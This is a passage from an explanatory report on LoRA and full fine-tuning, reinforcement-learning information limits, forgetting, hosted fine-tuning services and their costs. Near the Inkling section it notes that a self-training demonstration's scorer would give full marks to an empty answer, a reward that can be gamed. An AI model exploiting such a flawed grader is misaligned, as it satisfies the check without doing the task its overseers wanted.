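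A small independent reproduction supports the main supervised result. In mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, Qwen3-4B trained on 6,400 examples reached a final test loss of 1.8457 with both full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA, and 1.8489 with rank-1 LoRA. The best learning rate was again ten times higher for rank-256 LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Adapters on all the large matrices did slightly better than feed-forward adapters alone, but the training curves were too noisy for differences of this size to mean much.

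### How much an adapter can store

The slowdown at low ranks suggests a way to estimate what rank a job needs. Earlier research with synthetic data found that a neural network can store about 2 bits per weight. The total loss on a first pass through a dataset gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize it, typically about 1 bit per token. An adapter should therefore keep up with full fine-tuning as long as it has more than half as many weights as the dataset has tokens. This estimate is conservative, since a model can learn a general pattern without memorizing every example.

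The estimate fits the continued pretraining results from 2024. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights and could store about 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens of code hold up to 20 billion bits. The estimate fits the supervised programming results poorly. The 73 million tokens of training data held up to 73 million bits, and a rank-64 adapter could store about 320 million. The adapted model still solved far fewer problems than the fully fine-tuned one, so something other than capacity must have held it back. Thinking Machines Lab says it can't yet make accurate forecasts from such counts.

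Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) tested LoRA on the clinic's task. Baseten sells model hosting, so it also benefits if customers are satisfied with adapters. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 to 30,000 examples and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to run five pass-or-fail checks on each note. With 1,000 examples, ranks from 1 to 64 scored about the same as full fine-tuning. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 scored lower than full fine-tuning, but ranks of 8 and above still scored about the same.

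For this model, a rank-1 adapter has about 2.1 million weights, enough to store about 4 million bits. If each note has 1,000 tokens, the adapter should be full after about 4,000 examples, and its loss curve leveled off at around 5,000. That agreement could be luck, because in another calculation Baseten assumes that only 200 tokens per example count towards the loss, which would move the limit to about 20,000 examples. Rank 4 leveled off at around 10,000 examples, only twice the figure for rank 1, though by the same calculation it should have been four times.

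Baseten recommends rank 8 or 16 for up to 30,000 clinical notes, and this advice is probably sounder than the arithmetic. Its researchers think the notes need little capacity because they follow one template for different patients. They think a varied set of mathematical proofs of the same size would need a higher rank.

### The information argument for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adaptation matched full fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded correct final answers. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what later training adds. A larger run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave the same result.

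They had expected this from a count of the information that training supplies. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target for every token. In policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes a whole answer and gets one score at the end. The update from one answer is

$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$$

where $S$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely, and the advantage, $\text{Adv}$, measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts. $S$ depends on the model and on what it happened to write, but not on which answers are correct. All the information about correctness comes in through the advantage, so an update can't carry more of it than the advantage does. For a score of right or wrong, that is at most one bit.

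The Llama run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million weights. By the same reasoning, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits. The team predicts that LoRA could reproduce that training.

One bit per attempt is a ceiling, and most training falls below it. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, an attempt provides

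$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This equals 1 when the model is right half the time, but only 0.47 when it is right one time in ten, and zero when it always fails. A model that never earns a reward learns nothing, at any rank.

Other kinds of reward can provide more information per attempt. Scoring each attempt on a ten-point scale provides up to 3.3 bits, or about 1.1 million bits over the same run, which still fits in a rank-1 adapter. If the grader instead marked each of 100 steps in every attempt as right or wrong, the total could reach 32 million bits, well over the about 6 million that the adapter could store at 2 bits per weight. The team says its count may apply only to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end. Methods that also train the model to predict its surroundings could extract much more information from each attempt.

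The count also leaves out how easily training finds a good solution. An adapter can have enough capacity to store all the information the rewards provide and still learn slowly or become unstable. Later experiments found both problems.

### Reinforcement learning results since 2025

Hugging Face reproduced the rank-1 result with its own training library. A SmolLM3 model with 3 billion weights received about the same average reward with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning over 500 steps on mathematics problems. The comparison used rewards during training, not scores on new problems. mlsquare also reproduced the result, in a short run of 50 steps with a model of 1.7 billion weights.

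Results on other tasks varied more. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze found rank 1 good enough to teach a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to keep a growing list of names in alphabetical order, though full fine-tuning did slightly better. On a task that involved putting shuffled sentences back into a sensible order, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind higher ranks after 100 steps. The differences between ranks were even larger on long mathematics problems. The low-rank runs were still improving when they ended, so they might have caught up. These runs also used one scaling setting throughout, while Thinking Machines Lab compared each rank at its best learning rate.

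Training can collapse at high ranks. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 of the hardest problems in the collection that Thinking Machines Lab used for its larger run. Accuracy was 79% at rank 1, 77% at rank 32 and 73% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. With larger batches of 128 or 256 examples, rank 64 collapsed as well.

Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at high rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, the number of updates and how the learning rate changes during training. Thinking Machines Lab kept the rate constant, but in Kazakov and Javat's main set-up a constant rate made every method collapse, so they had to lower it gradually. A higher-rank adapter has more capacity, so these failures suggest unstable training rather than too little capacity. They are consistent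 with the claim that low ranks are enough, and they are a reason to start with a low rank.

Results in the same study also depended heavily on the base model. With Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open-weight model, the best LoRA runs scored under 3%, and another type of adapter scored under 4%. These models may have solved too few of the hard problems to earn useful rewards. If so, a different rank would not have helped.

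### Training with 13 weights

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the information argument to an extreme. Even at rank 1, ordinary LoRA trains millions of weights in a model of this size. Their method, TinyLoRA, can train any number down to one:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top} \qquad\text{with}\qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from splitting the original matrix $W$ into directions, and TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest in the main experiments. The small matrix $M$ sets how the update recombines those directions. $M$ is a sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$, each multiplied by a number $v_i$, and training changes only these numbers. Many layers can share the same few numbers.

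Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 weights, or 26 bytes. With 120 weights, the score reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of weights, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on worked answers has to store many irrelevant details, such as the writer's phrasing, along with what matters. In reinforcement learning, on their account, the features that lead to correct answers correlate with the reward and the rest averages out.

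The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned from training 13 weights. In the paper's other set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after, so part of the first gain may have come from adjusting to the test's format. The average score on six mathematics tests is more informative. It was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained weights, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

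TinyLoRA trains too few numbers to hold much mathematics, so the team suggests that the model already had the knowledge and training changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models, which may be because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics. TinyLoRA is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out an existing skill with a tiny update, but weak evidence that it could teach a new one that way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the method to prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new problems than on its training problems. This is possible because a change that fits into a few numbers leaves little room for memorizing.

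### Forgetting

Training a model on a narrow task usually makes it worse at other things, which researchers call forgetting. Two models that score equally on the trained task can differ in how much they have forgotten. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by averaging scores on three general tests of common sense and school science. After long supervised training on programming, the fully fine-tuned model's average had dropped to 0.414, while the model with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. The rank-64 adapter had also learned less programming, but at rank 256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. After training on mathematics, the general test averages were close, at 0.567 for rank 256 and 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

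Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weights by splitting each matrix into its main directions before and after training. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions unlike any of the originals, which the team calls intruder dimensions. When a small model reached equal accuracy under both methods, it usually forgot less with LoRA, but at high learning rates LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and the model forgot more than it did with full fine-tuning.

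The team then weakened these directions in finished models to see whether they caused the forgetting. In a Llama 2 model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder direction in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they weakened original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

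Intruder dimensions accumulate when someone trains a model on one task after another, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. When Shuttleworth and colleagues did this with six tasks and a small, older model, the model lost its earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem, and shared servers also run adapters this way.

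*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that even a single ordinary LoRA adapter can substantially reduce a model's performance outside the trained task. Adding a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the older skills recovered about 4 percentage points. Anyone who tunes a model for several uses should therefore retest the earlier uses, whichever tuning method they used.

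### Jobs that still call for full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning has the clearest advantage over low-rank adaptation in continued pretraining on billions of tokens, for example to add a language. Thinking Machines Lab agrees with the 2024 finding here, because the data exceed what an adapter can store. Someone without the memory for full fine-tuning can still use a high-rank adapter, but will probably need more data to get the same result.

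Memorizing a large collection of documents raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion weights that learns a collection of scientific papers well enough to name the relevant ones directly. A rank-128 adapter found 23.0% of the relevant papers in its first 20 answers and a rank-256 adapter found 23.7%, while a fully fine-tuned model found 32.2%. The adapters' learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, and a better rate might have narrowed the gap. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), storing twice as many documents in an adapter took about twice the rank, and higher ranks needed lower learning rates. Without that adjustment, raising the rank could appear to reduce capacity. Its experiments covered only 99 documents and ran once each.

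Multi-step procedures are the most disputed case, because LoRA has failed at them even with small datasets. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to guide customers through travel bookings, technical support and insurance claims, using 1,912 to 6,264 example conversations for each. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5. On bookings, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for carrying out the task, while adapters of rank 16 to 128 scored between 2.10 and 2.54. On insurance claims, the longest procedure, a rank-128 adapter scored 2.10, against 4.47 for full fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller on technical support, at 4.14 against 4.50. The adapted models nearly always ended their booking conversations, but they skipped steps or finished too early.

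Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab recommends that ratio, so an obviously bad learning rate doesn't explain the result. But they raised $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank, which multiplied the correction by 2 at rank 128, compared with 0.25 in Thinking Machines Lab's settings. The larger updates may explain why higher ranks did worse, but not why LoRA failed at rank 16, where both teams multiplied by 2.

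One measurement by Dennis and colleagues weakens the broader case that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. On bookings, the rank-32 adapter predicted the text of unseen conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89, but followed the procedure much worse. Thinking Machines Lab based its supervised findings on loss alone, so they don't guarantee that a model with an adapter will carry out a long procedure as well as a fully fine-tuned one. Dennis and colleagues tested only three procedures with one set of training settings, which is too little to rule LoRA out for this kind of work. A company that wants a model to handle insurance claims should test it on whole conversations before settling on an adapter.

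A low-rank adapter is the sensible first choice for the clinic's notes. Full fine-tuning is worth trying if the adapter still falls short after testing a range of learning rates and ranks, or if the model is small enough that full fine-tuning needs little extra memory, as with the 1-billion-weight model in *GRAFT*.

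## How hosted fine-tuning services work and who uses them

The clinic can train an adapter for its notes without owning graphics processors, because a hosted fine-tuning service can run the training. In 2026, OpenAI began closing its service for tuning closed models, while Thinking Machines Lab expanded Tinker, its service for tuning open-weight models.

### Uploading examples to tune a closed model

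Customers need to do very little to use OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares a file with one example per line, each containing a prompt and the answer the model should give. The clinic's prompts would be visit transcripts, and the answers would be notes that a doctor had approved. The minimum is 10 examples, but OpenAI recommends starting with 50 and rethinking the task or the prompt if those make no difference. It also tells customers to set up a test before training, because otherwise they can't tell whether the tuned model is better than the original.

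The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and a training method, and starts the job, which can take minutes or hours. OpenAI then returns a name for the tuned model. The clinic uses that name in its requests in place of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI runs the tuned weights on its own machines. OpenAI also keeps the versions from the last three passes through the data, so the customer can use an earlier one if the model improves at first and then starts to memorize its examples.

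OpenAI controls the loss function, and customers choose among preset methods. OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes these methods, which include supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and a form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning gives customers a little more influence because they decide how to grade the model's answers, but OpenAI still decides how those grades change the weights.

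OpenAI also receives the training examples. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company promised customers full ownership of their data and said it would not train other models on it. It runs automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them. When tuning of GPT-3.5 began, ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance* reported that OpenAI passed training data through two automated moderation systems and kept it for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Ruth McGuinness of the IT company Kainos advised customers to leave out sensitive content, which would be hard for a clinic that trains on visit transcripts.

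Google and Amazon still offered managed tuning of the closed Gemini and Claude models in May 2026, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026).

### Managed tuning of an open-weight model

With Google's service for open-weight models, Google again receives the examples and supplies the training code, but the customer keeps the tuned weights. If Google closed the service, the clinic would still have its current model but would need to train the next version elsewhere.

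The clinic can still use only the training methods and settings that Google provides. Suppose the clinic wants to reward the model for notes that pass an automatic check, such as whether every drug in the note also appears in the transcript. If the service accepts only examples, the clinic could use the check to pick good examples before training, but not to score what the model writes during training.

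### Writing the training loop with Tinker

Tinker allows this kind of scoring. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, it was the first product from Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Tinker breaks training into a few basic operations, and the customer writes a program that calls them in whatever order the job needs. Thinking Machines says that customers can switch to another base model by changing a single string of text.

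For reinforcement learning on the clinic's notes, each round might go like this:

1. The program calls `sample` with a batch of transcripts. Tinker's processors draft several notes for each transcript and send them back.
2. The clinic's own code scores the drafts, for example by checking the four headings and the drug names. Tinker takes no part in this step.
3. The program calls `forward_backward` with the drafts, their scores and a loss function. Tinker computes the gradients and adds them to a running total, without changing the weights yet.
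4. The program calls `optim_step`, and Tinker uses the total to update the adapter.
5. The program can call `save_state` to store the adapter along with the optimizer's running averages, so that training can resume from the same point later.

The program then loads the updated adapter into the processors that write drafts, and the next round begins. For supervised fine-tuning, the program skips the first two steps and sends reference notes to `forward_backward`. Because that call is separate from `optim_step`, the customer can add up gradients from several batches before making one update.

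Customers can use a ready-made loss function or write their own. When Thinking Machines launched the service, the ready-made options included cross-entropy (the usual loss for supervised training) and policy-gradient losses for reinforcement learning.

The dataset and scoring code stay on the customer's computer, but every transcript the model reads and every note it trains on passes through Thinking Machines' processors. In July 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reported that the company had committed not to train on customers' data but had not yet published a SOC 2 report, a common independent audit of security controls. Huynh was writing for Beam, which rents out graphics processors and competes with Tinker.

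Thinking Machines lets customers download any version they have saved, either as an adapter or, according to Huynh, as a complete merged model. The training program is harder to move to other software because the customer would have to rewrite the parts that call Tinker's own operations.

### How sharing a base model keeps Tinker's prices low

When the training loop runs on the customer's computer, Tinker's processors have to wait for it. After sending the drafts back, they have no more work for the clinic until its program has scored them. If the program crashes overnight, they might wait until morning. A customer who rented the processors by the hour would pay for the wait. Tinker charges by the token, so Thinking Machines needs to fill that time with other customers' work.

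LoRA makes this practical because customers can share one frozen copy of a base model during training, just as they can when running the trained model. Ten customers fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B would need about 1,280 GB of memory. With adapters of rank 32, which Huynh gives as Tinker's default, they would need about 29 GB: 16 GB for the shared weights and 1.3 GB for each adapter. Switching between customers' jobs also requires moving far less data.

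The saving matters most for very large models. Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines built for customers to tune, has 975 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, fully fine-tuning it for a single customer would take 15.6 TB of memory, or about 195 processors with 80 GB each, before counting activations. Few customers could keep that many processors busy. With a shared copy of the model, a customer can train an adapter for half an hour and pay only for the tokens.

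Tinker has therefore offered only LoRA. Its launch documentation listed full fine-tuning as a planned feature, but Thinking Machines still doesn't provide it. Someone who wants to continue pretraining on billions of tokens, where LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning, would probably have to rent processors directly.

### What a job costs

Suppose the clinic has 2,000 visits of about 2,500 tokens each, including the note, and trains on all of them twice. That makes 10 million training tokens. The table uses September 2026 prices from OpenAI's *Pricing*, November prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and Huynh's July estimate for rented hardware.

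| Where the clinic trains | Base model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | $25.00 | $250 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini | $5.00 | $50 |
| Tinker | Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 2.8 trillion weights | $32.00 | $320 |
| Tinker | Inkling, 975 billion weights | $5.61 | $56 |
| Tinker | Inkling-Small, 276 billion weights | $1.73 | $17 |
| Tinker | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights | $0.44 | $4.40 |
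| A rented A100 processor | A model with 8 billion weights | about $0.09 | about $0.90 |

Tinker's prices depend more on how many of a model's weights process each token than on the model's total size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token, and training it costs $1.18 per million tokens. Qwen3.8-27B is smaller but uses all 27 billion of its weights, and training it costs $4.10 per million tokens.

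The figure for rented hardware assumes that an A100 costs $1.30 an hour and processes 14 million tokens an hour. It is also a rough floor for the prices of a managed service for open-weight models, which has to recover at least its hardware costs. Huynh estimates that renting becomes cheaper than Tinker when the processor is busy 40% to 50% of the time. Based on the prices in the same article, the threshold appears to be lower for a model of this size. On Tinker, $1.30 pays for about 3 million training tokens, which the rented processor could process in 13 minutes, so renting is cheaper for anyone who keeps it busy more than about a fifth of the time. For a single job like the clinic's, though, the difference is about $3.50, far less than the cost of an engineer's time to set up the processor.

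Reinforcement learning adds the cost of writing the drafts. Suppose Qwen3-8B writes eight 500-token notes for each of 1,000 transcripts, each 2,000 tokens long. One pass on Tinker would cost $2.40 for writing the notes, at most $3.12 for reading the transcripts and $8.80 for training, or about $14. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine-tuning API* lists o4-mini training at $100 per hour, plus charges for the tokens used by any OpenAI model that graded the answers.

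On any of these services, preparing the examples would probably cost the clinic more than training on them. Correcting 2,000 notes at five minutes each would take a doctor about 167 hours.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model from creating new fine-tuning jobs. On July 2, it also barred those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will bar the remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

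Tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions follow on January 14, 2027. By then OpenAI will have shut down every model for which it lists a tuning price. A customer who trains a model just before the January 6 deadline can use it for little more than a week, though OpenAI says it may be able to provide dedicated capacity for longer in some cases.

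OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. In May, a participant in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had told worried customers to expect six months.

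In an email to developers quoted by Sawers, OpenAI said it was closing the service because models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", prompting is now cheaper and faster, and the company was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." A year earlier, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses, comparing it to a tailored suit.

OpenAI's price list supports the claim about cost. OpenAI charges 50% more for a tuned GPT-4.1 than for the original, and twice as much for a tuned GPT-4.1 mini as for the original mini. Drafting a 500-token note from a 2,000-token transcript with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs about 0.32 cents. For 0.22 cents, GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer and cheaper model that customers can't tune, could read the same transcript plus 6,000 tokens of instructions and example notes, and write the note. Luna would stay cheaper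 unless it also wrote more than about 800 tokens of reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output.

The fall in demand is harder to interpret because OpenAI had stopped adding new models to the service. The newest models customers could tune date from April 2025, so by 2026 they were choosing between tuning an old model and prompting a much better one. Some who chose prompting might have preferred to tune the newer model if OpenAI had allowed it.

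Customers raised this on the forum. One pointed out that only the GPT-4.1 models were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning, and asked whether the money already spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another complained that prices for new models had risen sharply, and a third guessed that OpenAI was short of processors. In a separate thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer suggested that the closure might save OpenAI money but "kind of hurts the main appeal of using OpenAI services". To replace the tuned models it shut down in October, OpenAI recommended newer base models that customers cannot tune.

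### Tinker since its launch

Thinking Machines released Tinker in October 2025, with support for models of up to 235 billion weights (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The service was free at first and began charging in November. By December it was open to everyone (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Thinking Machines has since added models that accept images, and several that can be trained on texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

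Customers have also faced price increases and model retirements. Huynh reports that in July 2026 Thinking Machines raised its prices by about 50% for reading and writing text and about 10% for training, citing the cost of computing. It had already retired every Llama model on the service on June 12, including the Llama-3.1-8B it had used for its own LoRA experiments, along with most of the early Qwen3 models. A shared copy of a base model is economical only if enough customers use it, which probably explains some of these retirements.

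Customers lose less when Tinker retires a model than when OpenAI does. Anyone who downloaded an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can still run it, because the base model's weights are public. A customer who wants to train the adapter further has to find another service or rent a processor.

Inkling followed on July 15, 2026. The model handles text, images and audio, and uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token. Thinking Machines says it is not the strongest model available, open or closed, and presents it as a good starting point for fine-tuning. The software developer Simon Willison notes that it comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify it and use it commercially. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company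 Moonshot AI.

To demonstrate fine-tuning, the company asked Inkling to train itself to answer without using the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training program, ran 96 training steps on Tinker and tested the result in about 27 minutes. Its scoring code gave 10 points to any answer without an "e" and none to the rest, so an empty answer would have earned full marks. The demonstration is good evidence that a model can operate the service by itself, but not that the tuned model gave useful answers.

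Few customers could run Inkling on their own machines. The weights take nearly 2 TB at 16 bits each and about 490 GB at 4 bits, which is still too much for six 80 GB processors. A customer can download an Inkling adapter and still depend on a company to host the base model. One outside host, Doubleword, shut down its copy on October 30, according to Doubleword's *Inkling*, and now recommends a model from Nvidia. Thinking Machines hosts Inkling, but that service is still in beta.

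Inkling-Small is easier to run. Thinking Machines previewed it in July and has since released the weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). At 4 bits, the weights take up about 138 GB, which would just fit on two 80 GB processors.

### Who uses these services

Most of the evidence about use comes from the companies that sell the services. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the previous August. That averages more than ten models per organization, so the total probably includes many trial runs. OpenAI's notices about closing the service don't include the number of remaining customers or the size of the drop in demand, so outsiders can't check the company's claim that fewer customers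 need fine-tuning.

When OpenAI opened GPT-4o for fine-tuning in 2024, it named two companies that had tried it, both of which sell AI systems. Distyl had the top score on a test of writing database queries, and Cosine led SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, with 43.8%. By July 2026, Thinking Machines was reporting 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified for Inkling with no task-specific tuning.

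Thinking Machines features 13 companies and two university research groups as users of Tinker on its product page. It doesn't give a total number of customers or any revenue. Bridgewater, an investment firm, is the only one of the 13 companies whose main business isn't AI or software. The others include three that build search tools and three that specialize in forecasting. Mercor and AfterQuery, which sell tasks or data for training AI, tune models mainly to show that their products work.

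The page compares some of the tuned models with closed models that nobody had tuned for the task:

| User | Task and measure | Before tuning | After tuning | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater | Filtering financial information, accuracy | not given | 84.7% | GPT-5.5, 78.2% |
| Architect Labs | Writing code for chip design, problems solved | 48.4% | 54.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, 54.5% |
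| Chroma | Finding documents, score from 0 to 1 | not given | 0.487 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.529 |
| Lightning Rod Labs | Predicting events in hospital, error (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.145 | GPT-5, 0.146 |
| Monoid Labs | Predicting world events, error (lower is better) | 0.230 | 0.152 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.195 |

Only Bridgewater and Monoid Labs clearly beat the closed model on quality. For several users, the larger gain was lower cost. Bridgewater's model costs about a fourteenth as much to run as GPT-5.5, and Chroma's costs about 0.3 cents per search, compared with about 6 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Glean, which makes search software for companies, reports that its tuned model helped halve response times at about the same quality.

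These results are advertisements, and the companies chose which ones to publish. Monoid Labs also changed its tools and training data between versions of its model, so its gain doesn't come from training alone. Krea, which makes image software, says its model matched Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90% of cases but gives no details of the test. Several of the closed models are out of date. For example, OpenAI has released its GPT-6 series since Bridgewater ran its comparison with GPT-5.5.

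At least five of the 15 users built on base models that Tinker had retired or planned to retire by October 23, 2026. They include Bridgewater, which used Qwen3-235B, and Architect Labs, which used Kimi K2.5. These companies can keep running their fine-tuned models, but they would have to start from a different base model to train a new version on Tinker.

In one of the two university projects, a Stanford team used the service to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write reasoning that another model could use to predict its answers. In a single training run, accuracy at detecting hidden influences on those answers rose from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 test questions.

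Researchers at MIT developed a way to teach a model new skills from expert demonstrations without losing old ones. In their test, the average score on six earlier skills fell from 65.5% to 56.0% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning but only to 65.4% with the new method, which also taught the new skill better. Idan Shenfeld, one of the researchers, says Tinker let the team try out ideas quickly. But the published experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't among Tinker's current or retired models, so the team probably ran it elsewhere. A count of papers that mention Tinker would therefore overstate how many relied on it for their results.

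## When changing the weights beats prompting or retrieval

People fine-tune mainly to get a fixed format or style, teach a narrow skill, add new facts, improve a model by trial and error, or make it cheaper or faster to run. Fine-tuning helps most when a task depends on patterns that take thousands of examples to convey, and least with facts, which retrieval can supply when they are needed. For other tasks, a good prompt often works as well, and the choice depends on how many requests the model will handle.

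A prompt can hold anything someone can write down, along with a limited number of examples, but the model has to process it again for every request. Training can use millions of examples and has to process each one only a few times. But anyone can correct a prompt in a minute and try it on a different model the same day.

### A fixed format or style

Fine-tuning can make an output format the model's default with only a few hundred examples, because every example repeats the format. A model that only has written instructions may depart from it. hamel.dev's *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?* describes two companies that tuned older models for this reason. Honeycomb had been putting the manual for its own query language in the prompt, along with many examples, and tuning worked much better. ReChat, which makes software for estate agents, needed replies that mixed text and data in an unusual layout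 so that its app could display cards and other interactive elements.

Newer models still differ in how reliably they follow a format. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) asked models to sort Reddit posts into four mental-health categories and answer with the category's name. With the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave no valid category for 15.1% of posts, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 always gave one. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned failed on 3.3%, so choosing a different general model fixed the problem more completely than fine-tuning did.

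The case for tuning is stronger when the output format is complicated. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a task with 51 subcategories and a fixed layout for the answer. Prompted general models scored 15 to 20 percentage points below the tuned local model on the main test, and 7.4 points below it on real data. GPT-5 sometimes invented subcategories. Software that restricts output to a fixed list would have prevented this, but the model could still have chosen the wrong subcategory.

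Better instructions can also fix a format. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an automatic prompt writer raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals, which made some nearly correct answers correct. The average response time fell from 66 seconds to 46 because the model wrote less. This was a single run of the prompt writer, but it shows that a low score can come from unclear instructions. The clinic should therefore try describing its note format in a prompt before it pays for training.

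### A narrow skill

Many skills are harder to describe than a format. An experienced analyst may classify thousands of reports consistently without being able to write down every rule. Fine-tuning can teach a model these rules from the analyst's past decisions, which is why a small fine-tuned model sometimes beats a much larger prompted one.

Three comparisons from 2026 test this. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* covers relation extraction, or identifying how the people, places or things named in a text are connected. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* covers classifying violent events for political scientists, and Huynh and Pham's study covers posts about anxiety. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the true cases and penalizes false alarms.

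| Task and measure | Tuned model | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction, average F1 on seven datasets | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights: 0.821 | GPT-5.4: 0.693; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.662 |
| Violent events, accuracy | ConfliBERT, 110 million weights: 79.7% | Gemini Flash, the best of those tested: 65.9% |
| Posts about anxiety, F1 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights: 0.812 | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.846; GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.806 |

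The prompted models were at a disadvantage in all three studies because they received instructions but no examples. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* acknowledges that examples, step-by-step reasoning or retrieval would probably have raised their scores. The tuned models had also learned how each dataset's creators assigned labels. This helps a company that wants its own labelling rules applied, but it doesn't make the small model better at interpreting text in general.

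Small models can do well on tasks like these. ConfliBERT is a version of BERT, an older kind of model that classifies text instead of writing it. It scored higher than a tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights, which reached 72.9%. On the anxiety posts, a BERT model adapted to mental-health text scored 0.831, also ahead of the much larger tuned Qwen.

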